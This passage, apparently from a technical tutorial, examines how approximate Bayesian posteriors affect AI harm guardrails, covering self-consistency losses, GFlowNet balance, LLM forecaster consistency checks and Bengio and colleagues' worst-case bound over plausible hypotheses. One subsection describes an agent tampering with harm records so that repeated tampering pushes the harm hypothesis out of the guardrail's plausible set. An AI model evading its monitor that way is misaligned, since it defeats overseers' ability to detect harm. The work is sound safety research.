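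For the narrow network in the worked example, the log of the ratio is −2.61 + (θ − 1)², which equals −2.61 at θ = 1 and −1.61 at θ = 2. If the network's posterior were exact, both values would equal the log evidence, so the difference between them proves that it is not exact. Apart from rounding error, the test has no false alarms. But hardly any trained network would pass it exactly, so it is more useful to measure how much the ratio varies.

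Schmitt and colleagues measure this with the variance of the log ratio:

V = Var_π[log p(θ) + log p(x | θ) − log q(θ | x)]

Here π is the distribution that supplies the values of θ, and it is chosen to be q. In the worked example, V is then the variance of (θ − 1)² under q, which is 2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.125.

When q is close to p, half of V approximates the inference gap. To see why, let r = log(p/q), which differs from the log ratio only by a constant and therefore has the same variance. Since p integrates to one, E_q[exp(r)] = 1. Taking logarithms and expanding to second order gives

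0 = log E_q[exp(r)] ≈ E_q[r] + Var_q(r)/2

The gap is −E_q[r], so KL(q || p) ≈ V/2. In the worked example, V/2 is 0.0625 nats, while the actual gap is 0.097 nats. The estimate is about a third too low because the expansion ignores the skewness of r, so V/2 is not an upper bound on the gap.

V also does not indicate the direction of the error. A network with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.866 has the same V as the narrow one, 0.125, but it gives a harm probability of 12.4%, while the narrow one gives 2.3%. The true value, 7.9%, lies between them.

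V also depends on the choice of π. With draws from the prior, V for the narrow network is 6, because the prior includes values of θ far from 1, where the ratio is largest. Schmitt and colleagues prove that if V is zero for a π with the same support as the true posterior, the ratio is also constant under the true posterior. Draws from q do not guarantee this support, so V can be zero for a network that misses a harmful mode entirely.

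### Self-consistency as a training loss

Schmitt and colleagues designed V to be added to the usual training loss. They average it over the training data sets and multiply it by a weight, which is zero at the start of training because q is still too poor to supply useful values of θ. The added loss slows training but not later queries.

They compared networks with and without the added loss, mainly by the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of draws. On a Gaussian mixture model, the added loss brought the estimated posterior closer to the true one at every number of simulations tested, from 256 to 4,096. All the networks appeared well calibrated under SBC, so SBC did not detect this difference in accuracy. In a problem about locating a hidden signal source, the added loss reduced the discrepancy from 0.39 to 0.27 when the networks were trained on 1,024 simulations.

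Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025) extended the method to real observations in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*. Computing V requires x but not the parameter that generated it, so training can also use data whose parameters are unknown.

They prove that only the exact posterior satisfies the criterion when the likelihood is known. If the ratio equals a constant A at every θ in the posterior's support, then q(θ | x) = p(θ) p(x | θ)/A. Both sides must integrate to one, so A is p(x) and q is the true posterior. This holds for any x, including data the simulator would almost never produce.

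Their main test uses the prior and likelihood of the worked example in ten dimensions, with one reading per dimension. They trained a network on 1,024 simulated pairs, then tested it on observations whose ten readings were all close to a common value, which they varied from 0 to 11. At a common value of 2, the standard network already failed completely. Its posterior had almost no spread, although the correct standard deviation is still 0.707 in every dimension. If harm means that the first parameter exceeds 2, such a posterior gives a harm probability near 0% or 100% instead of 7.9%. About 3% of simulated data sets lie at least this far from the centre, so these data are not especially unusual.

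Mishra and colleagues then added V to the training loss, computing it on 32 further data sets whose readings were centred on 3 and whose parameters were unknown. The posterior became almost perfect, even for observations well beyond both sets of training data. As few as four extra data sets gave a clear improvement. Extra data centred on 0, like the original simulations, did not help far from the centre, so the extra data had to differ from those simulations. With 100 parameters, adding V still improved accuracy substantially but left noticeable errors.

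The evidence from real data is more mixed. Mishra and colleagues modelled yearly changes in air traffic from 15 European countries to the USA, and compared each network with Stan, a standard MCMC program. They computed V on data from 4, 8 or all 15 countries. The table shows each network's Wasserstein distance from Stan's posterior, averaged over all 15 countries.

| Parameter | Standard training | V on 4 countries | V on 8 countries | V on 15 countries |
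|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the previous year | 0.161 | 0.070 | 0.054 | 0.009 |
| Effect of household debt | 0.154 | 0.112 | 0.068 | 0.014 |
| Size of the noise (log scale) | 0.304 | 0.282 | 0.170 | 0.011 |

The last column has by far the best results, but its training data included every country in the test. The column for eight countries combines eight that were in the training data with seven that were not. If the results for those eight were as accurate as in the last column, the other seven would have an average distance of about 0.35 for the noise parameter, slightly worse than with standard training. One badly fitted country could account for much of this. Still, the results suggest that the method is most dependable for data sets on which the network has minimized V. A user could retrain on each new query, but would then lose the immediate answer that amortization provides.

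Mishra and colleagues stress that the target is still the posterior of the assumed model, so the added loss does not correct misspecification.

### When the likelihood is also learned

Someone who has only a simulator can train a second network to approximate the likelihood and use it to compute V. Schmitt and colleagues did this on Two Moons, and 512 simulations with the added loss gave about the same accuracy as 4,096 without it. For a time series with 160 values, adding the loss reduced the discrepancy from 0.88 to 0.54.

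The proof no longer applies, though, because the two networks can agree with each other and both be wrong. Mishra and colleagues give the example of a posterior network that returns the prior and a likelihood network that returns a constant, which makes the ratio constant and V zero. A less obvious failure in the worked example is a pair of networks that treats the noise variance as 3 instead of 1. V is also zero for this pair, although its harm probability at x = 2 is only 4.2%.

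Both papers keep the ordinary losses on simulated pairs because these losses discourage such solutions. In the ten-dimensional test, a learned likelihood still improved on standard training, but its errors were larger than with the known likelihood, especially in the posterior standard deviation.

### Auditing a network trained on the same criterion

If the likelihood is known, V remains a correct measurement even after a network has trained on it. A user can compute the ratio for a new query at new values of θ, and any variation still proves an error. But training reduces variation where q supplies draws, so the remaining errors may lie mostly where it supplies none. A low V under draws from q is therefore weak evidence that q covers the whole posterior.

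The audit should therefore use values of θ from a source other than q. Suppose training produced a q that is proportional to the true posterior below θ = 2 and zero above it. V is then zero under draws from q. But among 200 draws from the prior, there is a 99% probability that at least one exceeds 2, where q's zero density exposes the error. As with defensive proposals, this works only if the other source produces values in the region that q misses.

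The audit loses most of its value when the likelihood is learned, because it then measures the agreement between two networks that were trained to agree. The user needs evidence that comes from neither network, such as new simulations. For example, if the likelihood network has learned a noise variance of 3 and the true variance is smaller, new simulations would show readings scattering less around θ than the network predicts.

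### Balance conditions in generative flow networks

Some hypotheses are structured objects, such as causal graphs. A generative flow network (GFlowNet) builds such an object in steps, for instance by adding one edge at a time. It is trained to produce each object h with probability proportional to a positive reward R(h). If the reward is prior times likelihood, this target distribution is the posterior over hypotheses.

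Several sequences of steps, or paths, may lead to the same object. The network therefore learns a forward policy, which gives each path a probability P_F, and often also a backward policy, which takes a finished object apart and gives each path back a probability P_B. *Trajectory balance*, the 2022 paper that introduced the path-level loss, trains the network to satisfy

Z × P_F(path) = R(h) × P_B(path | h)

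for every path, where Z is a learned constant. The backward probabilities of all paths to h add up to one, so adding up the equation over these paths gives Z × q(h) = R(h), where q(h) is the probability that the network produces h. This is the self-consistency criterion, with Z in the role of the evidence.

The training loss is the squared log of the ratio between the two sides, averaged over sampled paths. In practice it does not reach zero. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, prove that

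KL(q || p) + KL(p || q) ≤ c × √(2 × K × L)

Here L is half the average loss. The factor c is the total absolute difference between the forward and backward path probabilities, and is at most 2. K is large if the forward and backward probabilities differ on paths that training rarely samples, and infinite if they differ on paths that training never samples.

We can treat the worked example as a GFlowNet that chooses θ in a single step from a fine grid. The left side is then 0.25 nats. With draws from q and the best value of Z, L is 0.0625, but K is infinite because p/q is unbounded. With draws from the prior, K is about 8.7 and L is 3, which gives a finite bound of 2.4 nats. This is nearly ten times the actual 0.25 nats, far too loose for a guardrail. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can compute the distribution behind K in practice.

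A GFlowNet's own samples may cover the target poorly. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) illustrates this with a ring-shaped target, where a GFlowNet can keep sampling a region it already fits well while misrepresenting other probable regions. A low average loss on those samples would not show that the GFlowNet fits the whole target.

The location of an imbalance also matters. Da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, start with a perfectly balanced network and send extra probability mass, or flow, through one step. Let F be the original total flow, δ the extra flow, and D the set of objects that the network can still reach after that step. They prove that

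δ/(F + δ) × (1 − P(D)) ≤ TV(p, q) ≤ δ/(F + δ) × (1 − P_min)

where P(D) is the true probability of D and P_min that of its least likely member. Suppose the extra flow is a tenth of the original total, D holds half of the true probability, and its least likely member holds 1%. The total variation distance then lies between 4.5% and 9%, so a reported harm probability of 2.3% could correspond to a true one of up to 11.3%. Da Silva and colleagues note that the quantities in these limits are infeasible to compute for most realistic problems.

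Some networks also cannot achieve balance. Many GFlowNets that build graphs use graph neural networks, which cannot distinguish certain steps and must give them equal probability. Da Silva and colleagues construct a case in which two such steps lead to graphs with rewards of 4 and 8. If the second graph were a harmful hypothesis, it should get 67% of the two graphs' combined probability, but the network could only give it 50%. A balance check would at least detect this error.

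More troublingly, a network can reach zero loss and still learn the wrong distribution. This can happen in two GFlowNet variants that split the flow into a reward-related part and a learned remainder. If the training code does not fix the remainder at one for finished objects, the network can satisfy every equation while sampling in proportion to the reward times an arbitrary learned factor. Suppose a harmful hypothesis has a true probability of 10%, and this factor is 0.1 for that hypothesis and 1 for the rest. The network then gives it a probability of 1.1%. Da Silva and colleagues believe that some published experiments had this fault. On a popular accuracy measure based on average reward, the faulty variants scored 100% on all tasks tested, while a correctly specified GFlowNet scored between 81% and 97%.

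Flow consistency in subgraphs is a different audit. It selects small random sets of objects, rescales the network's probabilities and the rewards to sum to one within each set, and averages the total variation distance between them. On two tasks small enough to compute the distance over all objects, the audit's rank correlation with that distance was 0.99 and 0.90, and the audit was up to a thousand times faster. It needs the probability of each finished object, which the user may have to estimate by sampling paths. It also gives a high-probability upper limit on the distance over all objects, but that limit depends on the largest error over all sets of the chosen size, which the user does not know.

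### Coherence of probabilities for sentences

A language model that answers questions such as "Will this action cause harm?" may give only a probability, with no density or likelihood to evaluate. Its answers to related questions must still obey the rules of probability. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tests ten such rules, including that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one.

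They score a violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers. If a forecaster gives a to a statement and b to its negation, the score is

−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

This score is zero when a + b = 1. Answers of 50% and 60% score about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failure. The score is more sensitive near 0% and 100%, but that threshold is still lenient for rare harms. A forecaster that gives 0.1% to harm and 99% to no harm scores 0.005 and passes, although the second answer implies a 1% risk of harm, ten times the first.

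Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built on eight language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most answered 5,000 sets of related questions with known outcomes, drawn from prediction platforms and news articles. More consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. The correlation exceeded 0.9 for some consistency rules, including those on conditional probabilities, but other rules gave little indication of accuracy. These correlations are across forecasters, so they do not show that a coherent answer to a particular question is accurate. They may not hold for newer models.

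Any probability distribution passes all ten checks, however far it is from the true posterior. The table shows four of them for the worked example at x = 2. All the answers in the middle column come from the narrow network.

| Rule | Narrow network | True posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Negation: θ > 2 and θ ≤ 2 add up to 100% | 2.3% + 97.7% | 7.9% + 92.1% |
| Consequence: θ > 3 is no more likely than θ > 2 | 0.003% ≤ 2.3% | 0.23% ≤ 7.9% |
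| Conjunction: "θ > 1 and θ < 2" is no more likely than θ > 1 | 47.7% ≤ 50% | 42.1% ≤ 50% |
| Conditional: P(θ > 1) × P(θ > 2, given θ > 1) = P(θ > 2) | 50% × 4.55% = 2.3% | 50% × 15.7% = 7.9% |

Both columns are perfectly coherent, but only the second would lead a guardrail with a 5% threshold to block the action.

Questions that connect the harm to the data are more informative. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 2.3% probability that θ exceeds 2, which is the harm, before any reading. It also correctly gives a reading between 1.9 and 2.1 a probability of 2.1% overall and 7.2% if θ exceeds 2. The rule for conditional probabilities then requires the probability of harm after such a reading to be 2.3% × 7.2% / 2.1%, or about 7.9%, so an answer of 2.3% would violate the rule.

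The violation does not show which answer is wrong. The forecaster could raise the last answer to 7.9%, or lower the 7.2% to 2.1%, as if the reading had nothing to do with θ. Both changes make the answers coherent, but the second leaves the harm probability wrong. Coherence determines the posterior only if the prior and the likelihood are right.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve a forecaster by enforcing consistency. Their ArbitrageForecaster asks a language model several related questions and adjusts the answers until a trader could no longer profit from inconsistencies between them. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the rules it enforced, but not on the other rules, and they were no more accurate.

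## Worst case over plausible hypotheses

Averaging over an exact posterior can still give a dangerous action a low harm probability, because the true hypothesis may carry little weight. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) instead use the highest harm probability under any hypothesis that is still plausible. They prove that, with a probability the user can choose, this worst case is at least as high as the harm probability under the true hypothesis. The proof assumes exact posteriors, because errors in a network's posterior could push the true hypothesis out of the plausible set.

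### Harm under the true hypothesis

A hypothesis τ is a complete probabilistic model of how the observations arise. It also gives a harm probability P(H | x, τ) for every context x, which includes the proposed action. Let τ* be the true hypothesis and D the observations so far. The set of hypotheses is finite or countable and includes τ*, which has positive prior probability.

Bengio and colleagues compare the hypotheses to a committee in which one unknown member has the right theory. The majority can be wrong, but the committee's highest risk estimate is always at least as high as the estimate of the member who is right. The posterior determines which members are credible enough for the guardrail to consider.

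Suppose three hypotheses remain after some data.

| Hypothesis | Posterior probability | Harm probability of the action | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| B | 25% | 2% | 0.5% |
| C | 5% | 60% | 3% |

The products add up to 3.6%, which is the harm probability under the exact posterior. A guardrail with a 5% threshold would allow the action, even though the action causes harm 60% of the time if C is true.

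### Independent data

In the easiest case, the observations are independent draws from the same distribution, and each hypothesis predicts a different distribution. A theorem by Doob then implies that the posterior probability of τ* approaches one as data accumulate. From some number of observations onward, τ* therefore has the highest posterior probability.

Let τ̃ be the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior and harm probability, which is C in the example. Once τ* has the highest posterior,

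P(τ* | D) × P(H | x, τ*) ≤ P(τ̃ | D) × P(H | x, τ̃) ≤ P(τ* | D) × P(H | x, τ̃)

The first inequality holds because τ̃ has the largest product, and the second because τ* has the largest posterior. Dividing by P(τ* | D) shows that the harm probability under τ̃ is at least as high as under τ*.

The user doesn't know how many observations this takes. The log of the ratio of τ*'s posterior probability to that of another hypothesis τ grows on average by KL(τ* || τ) per observation. If that divergence is 0.001 nats and τ started with a thousand times the prior probability of τ*, the two posteriors become equal after about 6,900 observations. An acting AI system's observations are also rarely independent, because its actions affect what it observes next.

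### The true hypothesis keeps some of its weight

If the observations are not independent, the posterior probability of τ* may never approach one, but it is unlikely to fall far below the prior. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda used this fact in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) for a program that learns to imitate a person, and Bengio and colleagues adapt it to bound the probability of harm.

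The proof follows the inverse posterior, W = 1/P(τ* | D). Let p*(z) be the probability that τ* gives to the next observation z, and let m(z) be the average of the probabilities that all the hypotheses give to z, weighted by their current posteriors. Bayes' rule multiplies the posterior of τ* by p*(z)/m(z), so the next value of W is

W′ = W × m(z)/p*(z)

The observation really comes from τ*, so the expected value of W′ weights each z by p*(z):

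E[W′] = W × Σ p*(z) × m(z)/p*(z) = W × Σ m(z) ≤ W

The sum covers every observation z that is possible under τ*, and the probabilities m(z) add up to at most one. A supermartingale is a process whose expected next value never exceeds its current value.

By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that a non-negative supermartingale ever reaches λ is at most its starting value divided by λ. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share whose price never rises in expectation. If the price had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, an investor could expect a profit by buying now and selling at that point.

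Here the starting value is 1/P(τ*), where P(τ*) is the prior probability of the true hypothesis. Setting λ to 1/(δ × P(τ*)) shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(τ* | D) ≥ δ × P(τ*) at every point in time

If A, B and C start with equal priors, the posterior of the true one has at least a 95% chance of never falling below 1.7%. This probability is over the random data, with the true hypothesis held fixed. The guarantee covers all times at once, so a guardrail can check any number of actions without weakening it.

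No general argument could improve the limit much. Bengio and colleagues construct a case with two hypotheses in which the first observation has probability δ under the true hypothesis and is certain under the other. After that, both make the same predictions. If δ is 5% and the true hypothesis has a prior of 1%, its posterior has a 5% chance of dropping to 0.0505% and staying there, just above the theorem's limit of 0.05%. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), a survey of such methods, Ville's inequality is also quite tight in practice.

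### The plausible set and the harm bound

The simplest way to use this result is to divide the largest product in the table by the limit on the posterior of τ*:

P(H | x, τ*) ≤ max over τ of P(τ | D) × P(H | x, τ) / (δ × P(τ*))

With equal priors and δ = 5%, this is 3% divided by 1.67%, or 180%, which is useless as a limit on a probability.

Bengio and colleagues get a better bound from the plausible set. The user chooses a number α between 0 and 1 and ranks the hypotheses by posterior probability. A hypothesis is plausible if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all those ranked above it. The combined posterior never exceeds one, so every hypothesis with a posterior of at least α qualifies. If α is below δ × P(τ*), the set therefore contains τ* at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, and then

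P(H | x, τ*) ≤ max over plausible τ of P(H | x, τ)

The set is finite for any positive α, even if the list of hypotheses is infinite. The next table shows the set for the example, again assuming equal priors.

| α | Plausible set | Bound on harm | Decision at a 5% threshold | Guaranteed probability that the bound holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | A, B and C | 60% | Block | 88% |
| 0.1 | A and B | 2% | Allow | 70% |
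| 0.3 | A | 0.1% | Allow | 10% |

At α = 0.1, hypothesis C drops out because its posterior of 5% is below a tenth of the total. The bound is then lower than the posterior average of 3.6%, so this worst case is less cautious than an ordinary Bayesian calculation. A guardrail could avoid this by using the larger of the bound and the average, which would preserve the guarantee. A 95% guarantee would require α below 0.017, and the bound would then be 60%.

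### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions whose average rewards it has to learn. There are ten actions, each described by ten features that are either present or absent. A hidden list specifies which features are worth one point, and an action's average reward is the number of those features it has. Each reward is this average plus Gaussian noise with variance 1. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists is a hypothesis, and all have equal prior probability.

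If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the bandit explodes and the agent dies. The limit is the expected average reward of the best action, so an action whose average reward equals the limit has a 50% harm probability. The agent tends to choose actions with a high expected reward, but the most rewarding actions are also the most dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety. A guardrail removes every action whose estimated harm probability exceeds a threshold. Each episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if no action is left.

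The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes at different thresholds. The plausible set has two rows in the table because its results depended strongly on α.

| Harm estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Harm probability under the true hypothesis | Almost no deaths at low thresholds, but many at 10% |
| Posterior average | No deaths at low thresholds, frequent deaths at higher ones, and generally less reward than with the true hypothesis |
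| Worst case over the plausible set, low α | Few deaths and little reward, because the guardrail rejects almost every action |
| Worst case over the plausible set, high α | Frequent deaths, because the guardrail rarely rejects an action |
| Hypothesis with the largest product | About as cautious as the plausible set with a low α |

Knowing the true hypothesis didn't prevent deaths at the 10% threshold because small risks add up over many steps. If every action had a 10% chance of harm, the agent would have a 93% chance of dying within 25 steps. To keep that chance below 5%, the threshold would have to be about 0.2%.

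The definition of the plausible set helps explain the deaths at high α. At the start of an episode, all 1,024 hypotheses have the same posterior, so the nth in the ranking qualifies only if n is at most 1/α. With α = 0.1, an arbitrary tie-breaking rule selects ten hypotheses, and the guardrail excludes the other 1,014 even though they are just as probable.

The theorem does not support such values of α. The true hypothesis has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. The plausible set then starts with all 1,024 hypotheses, including the one in which every feature is valuable, and it shrinks slowly. If a false hypothesis differs from the true one by a single feature, each reward from an action with that feature favours the truth by 0.5 nats on average. It therefore takes about 20 such rewards, in an episode of 25 steps, for the false hypothesis to fall to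 0.005% of the true one's weight.

At intermediate values of α, using the worst case over the plausible set had no clear advantage over using the posterior average. The two performed similarly, with the worst case sometimes giving more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse.

Bengio and colleagues also measured how often the worst-case estimate was at least as high as the true harm probability, using an agent that chose actions at random and could not die. The theorem guarantees a frequency of at least 1 − 1,024 × α, so it guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001. For larger α, the measured frequency was well above the guaranteed minimum. However, for actions with a true harm probability of 50%, the estimate was usually too low when α was large. The high overall frequency came from less dangerous actions, for which an underestimate would have mattered less.

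The experiment computes every posterior exactly and always draws the truth from the 1,024 hypotheses. It therefore tests how useful the bound is when its assumptions hold, but not whether they would hold for an AI system acting in the world.

### When no hypothesis is true

The bound assumes realizability, meaning that the true hypothesis is in the set and has positive prior probability. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an undated forum draft, argues that this makes the guarantee circular, because checking that the set contains an adequate model of the world would amount to solving the problem the bound was supposed to solve. The draft also objects that the guarantee no longer holds at all if the assumption fails.

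Bengio and colleagues give an example of a serious failure. A coin is fair, but the only hypotheses with a positive prior are that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which favours one hypothesis by more than 10¹⁷ to 1. As the tosses continue, the favourite never stops changing. The plausible set usually contains only the current favourite, so if just one of the two hypotheses predicts harm, the guardrail will keep switching between blocking and allowing the same action.

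The charge of circularity is somewhat too strong, because the user only needs to know that one of the hypotheses is right, not which one. Bengio assumes a "sufficiently broad prior", and a broader set of hypotheses is more likely to contain the right one. But data cannot confirm that it does, and spreading the prior over more hypotheses leaves less probability for each, so α has to be smaller.

The guarantee can also survive small errors for a while. Suppose no hypothesis is exactly true, but one of them, τ′, always gives the next observation at least exp(−ε) times its real probability. The supermartingale argument still works for the ratio between the probability of the data under the whole mixture of hypotheses and their real probability. After t observations, it gives

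P(τ′ | D) ≥ δ × P(τ′) × exp(−εt)

with probability at least 1 − δ. If ε is 0.01, this limit is 22,000 times lower after 1,000 observations than at the start. A small enough α would keep τ′ in the plausible set until then, but no fixed α is guaranteed to keep it there forever. The resulting bound applies to the harm probability under τ′, which also has to be close to the real one.

Bengio and colleagues hope that future bounds will need only partial explanations of the data, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong. Users would no longer need a single hypothesis that is right about everything.

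*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same research programme, instead defines safety relative to the Bayesian posterior, not the truth. Its guardrail withholds an answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm, log(P(H)/(1 − P(H))), by more than a set amount compared with abstaining. By this standard, 3.6% is the right harm probability in the three-hypothesis example even if C is true. The paper explicitly excludes harm from honest mistakes due to a lack of data.

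### Continuous parameters and the choice of α

In the instrument example, θ is continuous, so each value has a prior probability of zero and no positive α is below δ × P(τ*). Cohen and colleagues consider requiring a countable set harmless in theory, because one can list all computer programs and give each a prior proportional to 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits. But if the shortest program for the true hypothesis is 1,000 bits long, its prior is around 10⁻³⁰¹, and α would have to be even smaller.

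The user also has to set α without knowing which hypothesis is true, and so without knowing P(τ*). This isn't a problem when 1,024 hypotheses have equal priors, because P(τ*) is 1/1,024 whichever one is true. In general, Cohen and colleagues recommend estimating P(τ*) and setting α a few orders of magnitude below the estimate.

*Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) gives a rule that solves both problems by keeping every hypothesis whose posterior is more than δ times its prior. The same proof shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true hypothesis always passes, and the user doesn't need to estimate P(τ*). With δ = 5%, the rule keeps a hypothesis whose probability has risen from one in a million to one in 100,000 and drops one that has fallen from 50% to 1%.

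The rule also works with densities, so it applies to continuous parameters. If the prior gives the true parameter value very little weight, the set is wider but still valid. *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes* (2020) applies the same ratio to unknown functions and finds that the set grows smoothly as the prior gets worse.

In the worked example, the rule keeps all values of θ between −0.95 and 4.95 when the reading is 2 and δ is 5%. Harm is certain if θ exceeds 2 and impossible otherwise, so the worst-case probability of harm is 100%. A guardrail using this rule would allow the action only for readings below about −0.62, which occur 33% of the time. A guardrail using the exact posterior and a 5% threshold would allow it 88% of the time.

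This result depends on treating each value of θ as a separate hypothesis. If the user instead treated the whole model, including its prior for θ, as one hypothesis, the harm probability would be 7.9%. The bound therefore depends on which uncertainties the user represents as separate hypotheses and which as chance within a hypothesis.

Other versions of the rule do not use the posterior. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) reviews one from 1970 that uses a running estimate of the parameter to predict each observation before it arrives. The rule keeps every hypothesis whose likelihood is at least δ times the probability these predictions assigned to the data, so better predictions produce a smaller set. This version still requires a likelihood, but *SLICE* (2026) develops confidence sets of this type for simulators whose likelihood ratios are unavailable.

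### Overcaution

For any action, there may be a hypothesis that agrees with τ* about everything observed so far but predicts that the action will cause harm. Both hypotheses assign the same likelihood to the data, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors. Bengio and colleagues list the resulting overcaution first among their open problems.

The original plausible set can exclude a twin whose prior is low enough. Suppose the twin's program is 20 bits longer than the true one, which makes its prior about a million times smaller, and τ* has nearly all of the posterior. The set then excludes the twin if α is above about one in a million. A 95% guarantee also requires α to be below 5% of P(τ*), so both conditions can hold only if P(τ*) is above about one in 50,000.

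The rule of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas does worse here. The ratio of posterior to prior is the same for the twin as for τ*, so the twin stays in the set whenever τ* does. With an unrestricted list of programs, the guardrail could block every action.

Bengio and colleagues suggest using a mentor who demonstrates safe actions. The imitation program of Cohen and colleagues gives some idea of how this might work. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns to that action. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the program asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

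The program was tested on a toy problem in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, with about half a million possible models of the agent and α set to 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the program requested help an average of 487 times, or in about 4% of the cases that called for a recommendation, and no client quit. A very small α can therefore be practical if help is available and the data can distinguish the hypotheses. But no two hypotheses in the toy problem agreed on all past data, so the test does not cover the hardest case.

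### Tampering with the record of harm

A guardrail usually learns about harm from records, and an agent might interfere with them. Bengio and colleagues consider one hypothesis that predicts when harm happens and another that predicts when harm is recorded. As long as the recording works, both predict the same data, so their relative weights never change. If the recording fails, the data fit the second hypothesis better, so more evidence shifts the guardrail's predictions away from actual harm and towards recorded harm.

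Suppose the hypothesis about actual harm has a posterior of 1% and the one about records has 99%. A proposed action would disable the recording equipment, and its probability of harm is 60% under the first hypothesis and 0.1% under the second. The posterior average is 0.7%, so an ordinary guardrail with a 5% threshold would allow the action. If α is at most 0.01, the plausible set contains both hypotheses, and a guardrail that applies the same threshold to the worst case of 60% would block it.

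This protection works only if the hypothesis about actual harm implies that tampering is dangerous, and the guardrail must block the first attempt. If the agent tampered ten times and the record showed no harm, the posterior probability of that hypothesis would fall from 1% to about one in a million. At α = 0.01, the hypothesis would no longer be in the plausible set, and the guardrail would allow the next attempt.

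## Harm bounds when the posterior itself is approximated

The worst-case bound over plausible hypotheses assumes that the guardrail computes every posterior exactly, but in practice it would have to use a network's approximation q. Bengio and colleagues, who proved the bound, list the effect of approximation error among their open problems. They also say, without explaining why, that approximating the plausible set is "much more difficult" than approximating the posterior alone.

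### A small error that removes a hypothesis

Suppose, in the three-hypothesis example, the network gives hypothesis C a posterior probability of 2% instead of 5%, and gives A the missing three percentage points.

| | Exact posterior | Network's posterior |
|---|---|---|
| A (harm probability 0.1%) | 70% | 73% |
| B (harm probability 2%) | 25% | 25% |
| C (harm probability 60%) | 5% | 2% |
| Average harm probability | 3.6% | 1.8% |
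| Plausible set at α = 0.04 | A, B and C | A and B |
| Worst-case bound on harm | 60% | 2% |

The two posteriors are close, with a total variation distance of 0.03 and an inference gap of 0.012 nats, about an eighth of the gap in the instrument example. The average harm probability can't change by more than the total variation distance, and it falls by 1.8 percentage points. The worst-case bound has no such limit, and it falls by 58 points. A guardrail with a 5% threshold would therefore allow an action that it should block. Using the larger of the bound and the average would not help, because the network's average is also below 5%.

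The bound falls so far because the plausible set has a hard cutoff. C ranks last, so it stays in the set only while its posterior is at least 4%. An error of slightly more than one percentage point removes it. If C's exact posterior were 4.01%, an error of 0.02 points would remove it. Even a very accurate network can therefore get the set wrong for some data.

The set also depends on hypotheses that the network rarely produces. In the exploding bandit problem, a 95% guarantee required α below about 0.005%. A hypothesis with that weight appears on average once in 20,000 draws from q, and the user would need about 60,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

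### A ratio condition that restores the guarantee

Bounding the ratio between the exact and approximate weights of the true hypothesis τ* is enough to restore the guarantee. The derivation below is not in the paper, but adds only one step to its proof.

Suppose that q always gives τ* at least 1/c of its exact posterior weight, for some number c of at least 1:

q(τ* | D) ≥ P(τ* | D) / c

With probability at least 1 − δ, the exact posterior of τ* never falls below δ × P(τ*), where P(τ*) is its prior. In that case,

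q(τ* | D) ≥ δ × P(τ*) / c

If the user chooses α below the right-hand side, then q(τ* | D) is greater than α. As with exact posteriors, τ* is then in the plausible set that the user computes from q, so the highest harm probability in that set is at least as high as the harm probability under τ*.

In the example, c is 2.5 if C is true. With equal priors, a 95% guarantee requires α below 0.67%, instead of 1.7% with exact posteriors. At that α, the network's 2% probability for C is enough to keep C in the set, and the bound is again 60%. At α = 0.04, the guaranteed probability is 70%, down from 88% with exact posteriors.

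A smaller α makes the guardrail more cautious. In the exploding bandit problem, a false hypothesis that differs from the truth by one feature stays in the set for about 20 informative rewards. If c were 10 and the network were otherwise accurate, the hypothesis would stay for about 25, the length of an episode.

The condition limits only how far q understates the probability of the true hypothesis. But the user doesn't know which hypothesis is true, so in practice the limit has to hold for every hypothesis that could be true, except those whose exact posterior has fallen below δ times their prior. Those can be excluded because δ already allows for the chance that the true hypothesis is among them.

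An additive bound is generally not enough. If the user knows only that each weight under q is within e of the exact one, the weight of τ* could be as low as δ × P(τ*) − e, which is positive only if e is smaller than δ × P(τ*). For a 95% guarantee, e must be below 1.7 percentage points with three equally likely hypotheses and below 0.005 points with 1,024. If the list of hypotheses is infinite, their priors get arbitrarily close to zero, so no fixed e works for all of them. Even with a limit of 0.05 nats on KL(p || q), q could still understate a hypothesis with an exact weight of 1.7% by a factor of about 50.

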